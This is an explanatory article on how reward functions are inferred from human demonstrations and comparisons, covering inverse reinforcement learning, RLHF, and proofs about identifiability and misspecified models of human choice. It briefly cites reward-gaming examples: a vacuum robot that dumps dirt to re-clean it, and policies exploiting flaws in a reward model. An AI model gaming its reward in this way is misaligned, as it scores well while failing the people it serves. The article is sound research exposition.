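# Why a reward inferred from human behaviour can differ from what people want

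## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a system uses people's behaviour to infer what they want. The system, called the learner, may watch someone carry out a task, ask them which of two results they prefer, or collect ratings. It then produces a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step of behaviour, where a higher total should mean better behaviour. Engineers can use that function to train a robot or a language model.

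Researchers infer rewards from behaviour because people are bad at writing reward functions by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Nobody knows exactly which function of the robot's sensors to reward, and a rough attempt often produces a robot that scores well without doing what its owner wanted. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over.

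Learning the reward function from people removes this source of error but introduces others. The same behaviour can fit many different rewards, and the learner has to make an assumption about how people choose, which may be false. The learner can therefore infer a goal that nobody has, even if its statistics are correct. Training a machine to maximise the learned reward then magnifies any error left in it.

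### A room with a rug

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates reward learning with routes across a room containing a rug. This section uses a smaller room and invented numbers to introduce the vocabulary. A woman stands on one square of a tiled floor. A rug covers the next square, and the door is beyond the rug. She can reach the door in two steps by walking over the rug, or in four by going round it.

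The square she stands on is the state. Each step is an action, and a policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. Suppose her reward function gives −1 for every step, because walking takes effort, +10 for reaching the door, and a further −3 for stepping on the rug. The return of a route is the sum of its rewards. Crossing the rug gives −4 and then +9, a return of 5. Going round gives −1 three times and then +9, a return of 6, so the detour is slightly better.

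Most definitions of the return also include a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t. At γ = 0.9 the route over the rug returns 4.1 and the detour about 3.85, so a woman who feels the same about the rug but is less patient walks across it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, notes that practitioners in that field usually set γ to 1, which removes the discount. The rest of the example also uses γ = 1.

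### Reasoning backwards from a choice

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the policy with the highest return. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the person already behaves optimally, so the learner has to find a reward function for which that behaviour is optimal.

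Read strictly, that turns every observation into a constraint. The learner keeps the reward functions under which the observed choice was the best one available and throws out the rest. This is brittle, since a single careless step can eliminate the reward the person really has. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the constraint with a probability. Their learner starts with a prior, a degree of plausibility for each candidate reward before anyone has moved. It then works out how probable the observed behaviour would be if a given candidate were the true one. Bayes' theorem combines the two into a posterior, the plausibility of each candidate after the observation:

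posterior of R ∝ (prior of R) × (probability of the behaviour under R)

To compute the last factor, the learner needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's reward produces the behaviour it sees. The usual one is that people are Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. If G(c) is the return of option c, then

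P(c) = exp(β·G(c)) / Σ exp(β·G(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options she had. The number β stands for her reliability. At β = 0 she picks blindly, and as β grows she makes fewer and fewer mistakes. Ramachandran and Amir apply the formula to each single action, valued by the return she could still achieve after taking it; Jeon and colleagues apply it mostly to whole routes. They also offer a justification. Take a person who on average comes within some fixed margin of the best return, and assume nothing else about her: the least committal description of her choices is this formula. It remains the standard assumption in recent work such as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

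The learner now watches the woman walk round the rug once. It starts with a 50% probability on each of two candidate rewards, one with the −3 penalty because she minds the rug and one with no penalty because she does not. If she does not mind, the route over the rug would have returned 8.

| | Return over the rug | Return of the detour | Probability of the detour at β = 1 | Probability of the detour at β = 0.1 |
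|---|---|---|---|---|
| She minds the rug | 5 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| She does not mind | 8 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Posterior that she minds | | | **0.86** | **0.54** |

The posterior at β = 1 is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), and the posterior in the other column is calculated the same way. One detour raises the learner's confidence from 50% to 86% at β = 1 but barely changes it at β = 0.1, where the learner would have to observe twelve detours in a row to reach 86%. The result therefore depends on β, which describes the woman but whose value the learner has assumed.

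Real problems have far more than two candidate reward functions, often infinitely many, so the learner can rarely calculate the posterior exactly. Ramachandran and Amir approximate it by drawing samples. Many later methods instead look for the single reward function that makes the data most probable, now often represented by a neural network.

### Comparisons, reward models and RLHF

Someone must be able to do a task to demonstrate it. Many people who could not steer a many-jointed robot through a backflip can still recognise a good one. For such tasks, Christiano and colleagues instead asked people to watch two clips, each one to two seconds long, and choose the better one. People could also rate the clips as equal or say that they could not compare them. The researchers excluded only the pairs that people could not compare.

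Jeon and colleagues point out that a comparison is the same kind of evidence as a demonstration with a shorter menu. The demonstrator chooses among all the routes she could have taken, the judge between two. With only two options the Boltzmann formula shrinks to

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B))))

with β now absorbed into the scale of the returns. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper of 1952. Only the difference between the returns matters. Equal returns make the choice a coin toss, a difference of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Chess players use the same idea when they read a probability of winning off the gap between two Elo ratings. It follows that adding 100 to every return would change no prediction, so comparisons can never reveal where the zero of the scale lies.

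The formula is also a model of human behaviour. It assumes that one number per option can express what a person prefers, so someone who tends to prefer A to B and B to C must also tend to prefer A to C. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as a motive for methods that treat preference as a game between competing policies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the formula as a local approximation to a more complicated process of judgement. Christiano and colleagues had to adjust the formula because it implies that a judge almost never errs when the options' rewards are far apart, whereas real people misclick and lose attention at a fairly constant rate. They therefore assumed that one answer in ten was random.

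Comparisons became important because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is based on them. RLHF trains a model to score well under a reward fitted to human judgements. Lambert traces the standard RLHF recipe for language models to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. The recipe starts with a model that has already learned to follow instructions and then proceeds in four steps.

1. Collect judgements. People read a prompt and two or more responses, and mark which response is better.
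2. Fit a reward model. This is a network, usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer, that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Training adjusts it until the Bradley–Terry formula, fed with its scores, makes the recorded judgements as probable as possible. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts.
3. Optimise a policy against it. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and a whole response counts as one action. The model writes responses to prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty holds the model near its starting point, because the score is only a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one, and pushing it too far can make the results worse.
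4. Deploy. The developer releases the optimised model to users.

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the first three steps ran at the same time. People kept judging new behaviour while the policy was still learning, which helped to stop it from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. They spent only between 30 minutes and five hours on each task. Developers of leading language models now use many rounds of training, and RLHF is only one part of the process. Another part is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, so the reward doesn't depend on a model of human preferences.

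### Which errors more data will cure

Inferring a reward from behaviour can be statistically sound and still produce the wrong reward. The inference is sound in this sense if the learner, as its data grow, converges on a reward function that fits the data under its assumptions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) hold a reasonable learning algorithm to the same standard. The reward it settles on must be compatible with what it observed, but need not be the true one.

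Some errors, such as sampling error, disappear with more observation. At β = 1, a woman who does not mind the rug will still go round it 12% of the time, and a learner that sees only one of these detours will wrongly infer that she minds it. The chance that she makes three detours in a row is below two in a thousand, so observing a few more walks would correct the error.

A third possibility is that the woman does not care about the rug but likes to pass the window on the way round, and gets +3 for doing so. The detour then returns 9 and the route over the rug 8. The difference is 1, just as it is if she minds the rug, so the two explanations assign the same probability to every walk she could take in this room. Their relative plausibility stays as the prior set it, however many walks are observed. Researchers call it partial identifiability when several reward functions fit even unlimited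 data equally well. Skalse and colleagues stress that this is often harmless, because a robot only needs a reward with the same best policy as the true one, and in this room either candidate sends it round the rug. But in a room with a rug and no window, a robot that had learned the window reward would walk straight over the rug.

Suppose instead that a chair stood on the rug the whole time, so the woman had only one way to the door. Her detours are then no evidence of whether she minds walking on the rug, but a learner that assumes both routes were open counts each detour as evidence that she does. At β = 1, each detour multiplies the learner's odds that she minds by about six, and after ten walks those odds are roughly 75 million to one. If she does not mind, the additional data have only made the learner more certain of something false. This mistake about the available options is one form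 of model misspecification, and a wrong β or a wrong discount is another. The model is also misspecified if the person knows that a machine is watching and acts to teach it, a possibility that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note standard IRL does not allow for.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) describes it as well known that the standard models of human behaviour are false in most applications. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate write that nobody will realistically eliminate either ambiguity or misspecification, except possibly in very narrow domains. This is a judgement, not a theorem, but the example of the room with the rug suggests why they hold it. The example involves only two routes and three candidate motives, yet a competent learner already fails in two ways.

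### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof can show that no algorithm will recover a certain fact from a certain kind of data. Skalse and Abate prove their results about models of how people choose, so each result applies to every IRL method that uses the same model. But the proofs cannot show whether people actually choose that way.

In a simulation, the experimenter writes the true reward, hides it from the learner, and then measures how far off the learner was. Ramachandran and Amir did this in randomly generated environments of 10 to 1,000 states. In some runs, Christiano and colleagues replaced their human judges with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Simulations let experimenters measure losses exactly and isolate one cause at a time, but the simulated person makes only the mistakes that a programmer thought to include.

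Studies with people reveal the other mistakes, and some surprises. On a few tasks, the agents that Christiano and colleagues trained on human judgements did better than agents trained on the task's own reward, possibly because the judges' preferences gave more guidance along the way. The drawback of these studies is that they usually use a small artificial task, in which the "true" reward is whatever the experimenter asked people to care about. The methods also work well together. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) used proofs, computer-generated preferences and choices collected from people to study what people's preferences between clips depend on.

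Once a model is in public use, there is no true reward to compare it with. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem on a smaller scale when they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. No reward function for the backflip existed, so they could only judge the results by watching videos. Observers of a deployed model can establish that a pattern of behaviour occurs, and how often, under conditions that no laboratory reproduces. Finding the cause is much harder, because ambiguous data, an incorrect model of human behaviour and strong optimisation may all have affected the same system, and developers seldom publish the human judgements they used to train it.

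## Proofs about what unlimited data cannot settle

If every step has a reward of zero, all policies earn the same return, so any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell pointed this out in 2000, in the paper that introduced inverse reinforcement learning. If a learner looks only for a reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal, no amount of data can rule out a reward of zero everywhere.

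The learner therefore needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested heuristics, such as preferring the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, report that most methods, including the most popular ones, still pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and treat it as the true one.

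A learner with a probabilistic model of the human can easily rule out the zero reward. If the reward were zero, a Boltzmann-rational woman would pick her route at random, so a learner that sees her walk round the rug 73% of the time can conclude that it isn't. Other ambiguities remain even with a probabilistic model.

### Potential shaping

Suppose three squares, A, B and a goal, lie in a line, and a person walks from A to the goal in two steps. The step to B has a reward of 0, the step to the goal has a reward of 10, and the discount γ is 0.9, so the return from A is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

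In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell published a recipe, potential shaping, for changing a reward function without changing which policies are best. It starts from a potential Φ, an arbitrary number for each state that has to be zero wherever the task ends. The new reward for a step from state s to state s′ is

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ(B) is 5 and the other two potentials are zero, the reward for the step to B is now 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the reward for the step to the goal is 10 − 5 = 5. The return from A is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5, which is 9 again.

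The numbers agree because the potential of B cancels out of the return. It is added as γΦ(B) on arrival, then subtracted as Φ(B) one step later, when the discount multiplies it by γ. On a longer walk the same cancellation happens at every square along the way, leaving only the potential of the starting square. If Φ(A) were 3, every route from A would return 3 less than before, so their order and the gaps between them would not change.

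The Boltzmann formula depends only on the differences between the values of the available actions. At B, shaping lowers each of these values by Φ(B), so the factor exp(−βΦ(B)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. A person with reward R and a person with reward R′ therefore choose each action with the same probability, including the mistaken ones.

The two rewards describe very different people. Someone with R cares only about the goal, while someone with R′ gets half of her return from reaching B. A robot that only has to walk the line can use either reward, but a psychologist cannot learn from any number of walks whether the person values B for its own sake.

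### Sorting rewards by the data they produce

Skalse and colleagues developed a general way to decide when such an ambiguity matters. For a given kind of data, they group two reward functions together if people with those rewards would produce the same data, however long anyone observed them. An ideal learner can find the right group but has no evidence about which reward in it is the true one.

They then group the reward functions again, this time by what an engineer wants to compute. Two rewards belong together in this grouping if they lead to the same result, for instance the same best policy. If f(R) stands for the data and g(R) for the result, the application tolerates the ambiguity of the data when

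f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

For example, a dislike of the rug and a liking for the window are in the same group under f. They are also in the same group under g if the engineer is planning for the same room, but not if the engineer is planning for a new room with no window. In that case, better analysis of the same walks would not help, because anything calculated from ambiguous data is at least as ambiguous as the data.

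Besides potential shaping, the proofs rely on redistribution, which raises the reward for one possible outcome of an action and lowers it for another so that the action's average reward stays the same. A step that can never happen in the environment doesn't affect any average, so its reward can take any value.

The table gives the main results for a learner that has unlimited data and knows the environment, the discount and, where people make errors, the value of β.

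| What the learner observes | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Choices of an optimal person in every state | Everything except which actions are best in each state |
| Choices of a Boltzmann-rational person in every state | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs from a starting state | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable steps |
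| Noiseless comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Always the scale and the rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, everything about single steps except their order and which of them pay zero |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete runs from a starting state | At least the scale, shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable steps; the full extent is unknown |

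The result for optimal people assumes that someone with several equally good actions will sometimes take each of them. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere for anyone who consistently avoids some action, since that reward would make all actions equally good and she would sometimes take each one. The result also assumes that the learner sees a choice in every state. If the learner sees only the paths an optimal person takes, it learns very little about places she never goes, except that they are not attractive enough for her to go there.

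### Why a judge's mistakes carry information

Under the Boltzmann model, comparisons by people who make errors reveal more about the reward than comparisons by people who never do. A judge who never errs always prefers a return of 10 to a return of 4 or 9, so her answers reveal only the order of the returns. A Boltzmann-rational judge errs more often when the two returns are close. With unlimited data, the learner knows the exact frequency of each answer and can solve the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference between the two returns.

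When chance affects outcomes, the best action can depend on how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a safe action leads to an outcome worth 4, and a risky one leads with equal chance to an outcome worth 10 or to nothing. The risky action is worth 5 on average, so it is the better choice. If the top outcome were worth only 6, the risky action would be worth 3 on average, and the safe one would be better. A judge who ranks the three outcomes without error gives the same ranking in both cases, so a learner cannot tell from the ranking which action to take.

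Longer stretches of behaviour sometimes resolve this. If the person could collect the outcome worth 4 twice in a row, the pair would return 7.6 at γ = 0.9, which is less than 10 but more than 6, so one more comparison would resolve the ambiguity. The ambiguity of noiseless comparisons therefore depends on the environment. Choices between gambles also help. Skalse and colleagues prove that errorless preferences between gambles over complete runs determine the reward except for its scale, shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable steps.

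The advantage of noisy judges depends on knowing exactly how they err. If a judge gives the wrong answer one time in ten regardless of the gap in reward between two outcomes, every pair of unequal outcomes produces the same 90%, and the learner can recover only their order. Even if the Boltzmann form is correct, the learner has to know β, because a gap of 1 at β = 1 produces the same answers as a gap of 0.5 at β = 2. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result relies heavily on the precise structure of the noise and on infinite data. It is best read as a statement about the Boltzmann model, since experiments are needed to determine whether human error contains this information.

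### The same environment and a changed one

Most of the ambiguity is harmless to an engineer who wants an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. Demonstrations by optimal or Boltzmann-rational people are enough to find one, and so are noisy comparisons. Noiseless comparisons are not enough, as the example of the safe and risky actions shows. Shaping raises or lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and redistribution does not change the average reward of each action, so neither can change which action is best.

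This reassurance applies only to the optimal policy. Practical reinforcement learning often fails to reach that policy, so the ranking of the other policies matters too. A learner that has observed only optimal choices can infer the best action in each state, but not whether the second-best action is nearly as good or disastrous.

A change in the environment causes more serious trouble. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal chance. Under one reward function, both states give a reward of 0. Under another, they give +100 and −100. The expected reward is 0 either way, so an optimal or Boltzmann-rational person would behave identically under both functions. Now let the odds shift to 60:40 in favour of the first state. The action is still worth 0 under the first function but is worth 20 under the second. If a safe alternative gives 5, a robot should avoid the action under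 the first function and take it under the second, but it cannot tell from the original demonstrations which function is correct.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that data from an old environment put no constraint on the average rewards, in a new environment, of actions whose outcome probabilities differ between the two. Whatever average rewards are assigned to those actions, some reward function produces all of them in the new environment and still fits the old data perfectly. The proof applies to any data that could in principle be calculated from the average values of actions, including demonstrations under all the standard models of human behaviour. The result matters for the common practice of training in a simulator whose physics differs slightly from that of the real world.

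The change in the odds can be tiny. If they move only from 50:50 to 51:49, rewards of +5,000 and −5,000 still make the action worth 100. Limiting the size of rewards is a partial defence, because small changes in the odds do great damage only if rewards can be enormous. A learner restricted to rewards between −100 and +100 would value the same action at between −2 and 2. The theorem does not determine which of the fitting rewards a particular algorithm will choose. An algorithm that favours small rewards would choose 0 and 0 in the example, which is right only if the person is indifferent.

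Comparisons avoid this problem. A judge who sees the two outcomes side by side will nearly always choose the one worth +100, so the table does not list redistribution beside noisy comparisons. Comparisons do leave open the reward of steps that are impossible in the old environment. If the new environment makes such a step possible, no judge will have compared it with anything.

### Rewards for actions and rewards for outcomes

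The transfer theorem applies only if the reward for a step can depend on the state it leads to, as Skalse and colleagues assume. Many other authors let the reward depend only on the current state and the action. Each action in a given state then has a single reward, so reward cannot be redistributed among its outcomes.

A smaller transfer problem remains, and the line of three squares shows it. If a side door at A pays 6 and ends the walk, it is worse than walking on to the goal, which returns 9 under both R and the shaped reward R′. Suppose the floor then becomes slippery, so that the step from A reaches B only half of the time and otherwise ends the walk. Under R, walking on is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, and the door is better.

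A learner that inferred the shaped reward might have assigned the 4.5 to the action of leaving A and the 5 to the action of leaving B. It would now value walking on at 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 6.75 and ignore the door. If it had assigned the 4.5 to arriving at B, it would collect that amount only half the time and would correctly estimate the value as 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5. Potential shaping over outcomes preserves the best policies in every environment with the same discount, but a shaped reward that depends only on actions includes the old odds and is wrong once they change.

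### Observing people in several environments

One remedy is to watch the same person on both floors. Let x be the reward for leaving A, y the reward for leaving B, and d the reward for the door. If the learner knows β, it can infer from how often she makes each choice that walking on is worth 3 more than the door on the dry floor and 1.5 less than the door on the slippery floor. So x + 0.9y = d + 3 and x + 0.45y = d − 1.5. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.45y = 4.5. Hence y is 10, and x is 6 less than d, as in the true reward. The only remaining uncertainty is that x and d could both be shifted by the same amount, which would not change her choices.

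Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that observing a demonstrator in several environments reduces the ambiguity about the reward. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they assumed that the demonstrator balances return against randomness in a specific way and that rewards depend only on the state and the action. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) summarises this line of work as showing that two environments can be enough if they differ sufficiently. Amin, Jiang and Singh had shown in 2017 that a learner that chooses the tasks itself can identify the reward if it sees the person's whole policy in each task.

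What feedback from an environment can reveal about a reward depends on which behaviours the environment allows. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of steps on a rug or past a window. In the room with the rug, the only alternative to crossing it leads past the window, so feedback from that room can determine only the difference between the two weights. Feedback from a room without a window would determine the weight of the rug. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that if a second environment allows contrasts between features that the first does not, some wrong reward is consistent with all possible feedback from the first environment but not with all possible feedback from the second. This holds even with unlimited demonstrations,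 comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it helps to choose the environments well. Villin and colleagues give an algorithm that lets the learner choose them. It first cycles through all the available environments to roughly estimate the reward, then requests demonstrations wherever they would add the most information about it. For the available environments, the loss in true return shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments there are. Any other environment may depend on some aspect of the reward that none of the available ones can reveal, and that part of the loss remains however many demonstrations the learner receives.

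They tested the method on simulated experts. When the environments differed in irregular ways, a version that skipped the initial cycle lost about a third less return in unseen environments than a learner that visited each environment in turn. When the environments were all about equally different, the advantage was only 9%, and nearly all the benefit came from simply having several environments. In a set of 100 random mazes, the same version needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. It often requested unsolvable mazes. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, and the learner can infer from this that all the squares she can reach are worth the same to her.

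Larian and colleagues have a teacher pick a few environments that together cover all the available contrasts, then pick queries within them. In simulated grid worlds, the resulting rewards caused no loss in layouts the teacher had not used. With demonstrations, the teacher needed 4.3 grids on average. Randomly picked queries used a similar number, 5.2, but did worse, so the choice of grids and queries mattered more than the number of grids. However, the teacher already knows the true reward function. The experiment shows that a small, well-chosen set of data can be enough, but not how to find such a set when nobody can write the reward down, which is the usual reason for learning it.

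They also compare kinds of feedback. With five queries, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, because a single demonstration implies that the chosen route is better than all the others. With unlimited queries, comparisons narrowed it down most, because a judge can compare any two routes, including those with different starting points. In the proof, a demonstrated route counts as better than every other route from the same start. That is reasonable when each action has only one possible outcome, as in their simulations. When outcomes depend on chance, a good decision can end badly, and the example of the safe and risky actions shows that a perfect ranking of outcomes may not reveal which action a person would choose, even though one demonstration would.

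### Acting well under every reward that fits

When no second environment is available, Lazzati and Metelli propose that the learner choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit the behaviour, rather than commit to one of those rewards. That is, it chooses the x that minimises the maximum of L(R, x) over all fitting rewards R, where L(R, x) is the loss from doing x when R is the true reward.

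If rewards in the earlier example must lie between −100 and +100, the rewards that fit the data give the action whose odds shift to 60:40 a value anywhere from −20 to 20. The safe alternative is worth 5. Taking it loses at most 15, and taking the risky action loses at most 25, so a robot that has to commit to one of them should take the safe option. These worst cases depend on the limits the engineer sets for rewards. Without limits, both losses would be unbounded, and comparing them could not favour either option.

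This approach also measures how severe an ambiguity is. Skalse and colleagues test only whether an application tolerates an ambiguity, and Lazzati and Metelli object that a failure may be trivial or catastrophic. In Lazzati and Metelli's demonstration, a simulated driver, Alice, attaches different values to balls, squares and triangles on a road, and the learner estimates how much she prefers one driving policy to another. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that fit the feedback give differences between −0.62 and 1.02. The learner reports the midpoint, 0.2, which guarantees an error of at most 0.82; the true value is 0.39. If the learner had used an arbitrary reward that fit the feedback, the guaranteed limit on its error would have been 1.64.

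The guarantee holds but is weak, because the range includes zero and so the learner cannot tell which policy Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli accept that some problems have no robust solution and require either more feedback or a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm only estimates a preference between two policies. They define the robust choice of policy for a new environment but give no efficient way to compute it.

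### People who do not discount exponentially

All the results in the table assume exponential discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by γ^t. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, which weights it by 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2025) extend the analysis to any form of discounting, including hyperbolic, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

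A person who discounts hyperbolically can change her mind about a plan partway through it, which makes it hard to say what she wants. Suppose joining a gym has a utility of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits that follow 30. She weights a utility t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), so with k = 1 the weights for the three steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 and prefers it to going home. Once she has joined, she values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1 and would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

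Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways people deal with preferences that change over time. A resolute person joins a gym and sticks to her plan to exercise. A naive person joins but then goes home instead. A sophisticated person foresees that she will not exercise and never joins. Each type has its own version of the Boltzmann model. For naive and sophisticated people, the remaining ambiguity resembles potential shaping, in that raising or lowering the value of every action in a state by the same amount leaves behaviour unchanged. But no simple formula like the one for R′ gives the altered rewards, so an engineer has to work them out backwards from the end of the task.

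The consequences are worse than under exponential discounting. Suppose a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 stands at A on the line with the side door and a dry floor. Walking on gives a reward of 0 and then 10, which is worth 5 to her, so she usually takes the door for 6. She would behave the same way if walking on gave 5 and then 0. A machine that plans with γ = 0.9 should walk on in the first case, for a return of 9, but take the door in the second, where walking on returns only 5.

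Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment where the task must end within a fixed number of steps, and for any true reward, another reward produces identical behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The proof requires only that the person's weight for the next step differs from the machine's discount factor γ, so it also covers an exponential discounter who is more or less patient than the machine. Even when that weight matches, the problem remains in some environments. If γ = 0.9, for example, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1/9 also gives the next step a weight of 0.9, but gives the step after that about 0.82 instead of 0.81, and this difference is sometimes enough to change which policies are optimal.

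The ambiguity does not affect predictions of what she will do in the same environment, because every reward that fits her behaviour gives the same prediction. It becomes a problem if a machine is supposed to act for her more consistently than she does herself. Somebody must first decide whether her wishes before or after joining the gym should count, which the mathematics does not settle. Skalse and Abate also leave it to psychologists to establish whether real people are closer to the resolute, the naive or the sophisticated type.

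## Proofs about wrong assumptions on how people choose

Most of the proofs so far assume that the learner knows how the person turns her reward into behaviour. A learner that does not know this has to infer both it and the reward from the same behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the learner cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

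### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner covers everything about how she decides, including her biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function could explain her behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, returns exactly the policy she follows.

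Suppose a woman takes the salad whenever a buffet offers salad and cake. At least three explanations fit:

| Her reward | Her planner | What a robot should serve her |
|---|---|---|
| She likes salad | She picks what she likes most | Salad |
| She likes cake | She picks what she likes least | Cake |
| She likes both equally | She takes salad out of habit | Either |

Each explanation predicts her choices perfectly. Every reward function fits them when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. Watching her in more environments would remove much of the ambiguity if the learner knew the right model of how she chooses. Here it does not help, because a cake lover who always picks what she likes least will take the salad at every buffet, just as a salad lover who picks her favourite would.

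A learner in this position cannot act safely either. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a robot that always serves salad loses 2 if she loves cake and hates salad. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two loses 1 on average, and no other way of serving her guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from Everitt and colleagues, who proved in 2017 that for any policy there is some reward under which the policy's regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

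### Whether simplicity picks out the right pair

The idea that someone who always avoids cake loves it is contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether preferring simplicity works here. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They assumed the learner knew the person's whole policy and was unsure only how to split it into a planner and a reward.

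Their argument starts from the simplest pair that fits. A program for that pair becomes a program for the policy if someone adds a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But a program for the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of these pairs:

- a planner that returns this policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
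- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.

All three pairs are close to the minimum length, but none is useful. A robot given a zero reward has no goal. The pair that rewards whatever the person does treats her as perfect, so it implies that if she misses a train, she wanted to miss it. A robot using the last pair would do anything except what she does.

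The pair of planner and reward that people would recognise as right has to contain more information, because it has to record which of a person's actions were mistakes and how bad they were. One example is anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to affect what people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted their offers, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner has to reproduce that difference and classify the right part of it as error. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the policy does not contain these judgements, since people disagree about them. When Slovic and Tversky asked participants in 1974 which choice between gambles was rational, they disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

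This part of the argument is a conjecture, because a proof would need a formal definition of the right planner and reward, and anyone who had one would already have solved most of the problem. The result about opposite rewards is firmer. If a planner and a reward together fit a person's behaviour, they still fit when the signs of both are reversed, and the program is longer by little more than two minus signs. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to infer what the person wants rather than its exact opposite.

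The difference in complexity between the pairs depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the right pair could be a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, one in which operations like reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers take only a short program. The complexities then differ by at most a constant, whose size they leave open. Even a small constant could matter, because under the usual simplicity prior each additional bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so a difference of ten bits means odds of about a thousand to one. A simplicity prior might therefore favour the true reward over its opposite, but the proof doesn't guarantee this, and the prior might favour the opposite in another reasonable language.

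Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. A measure that also counts running time penalises the planner that looks for the highest immediate reward, because that planner has to run the person's policy once for every available action, while the habit explanation runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring only the reward to be simple also favours habit, since no reward is simpler than zero, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the other two pairs. Some people have suggested that the planner and reward should be about equally complex, but a learner could satisfy that by treating the person as acting from habit in half of all situations and choosing perfectly in the rest.

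### Assumptions that would break the tie

People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable decision. They call these normative assumptions, because they cannot be learned from observation alone. Boltzmann-rationality is one such assumption, though they think a weaker one would be enough.

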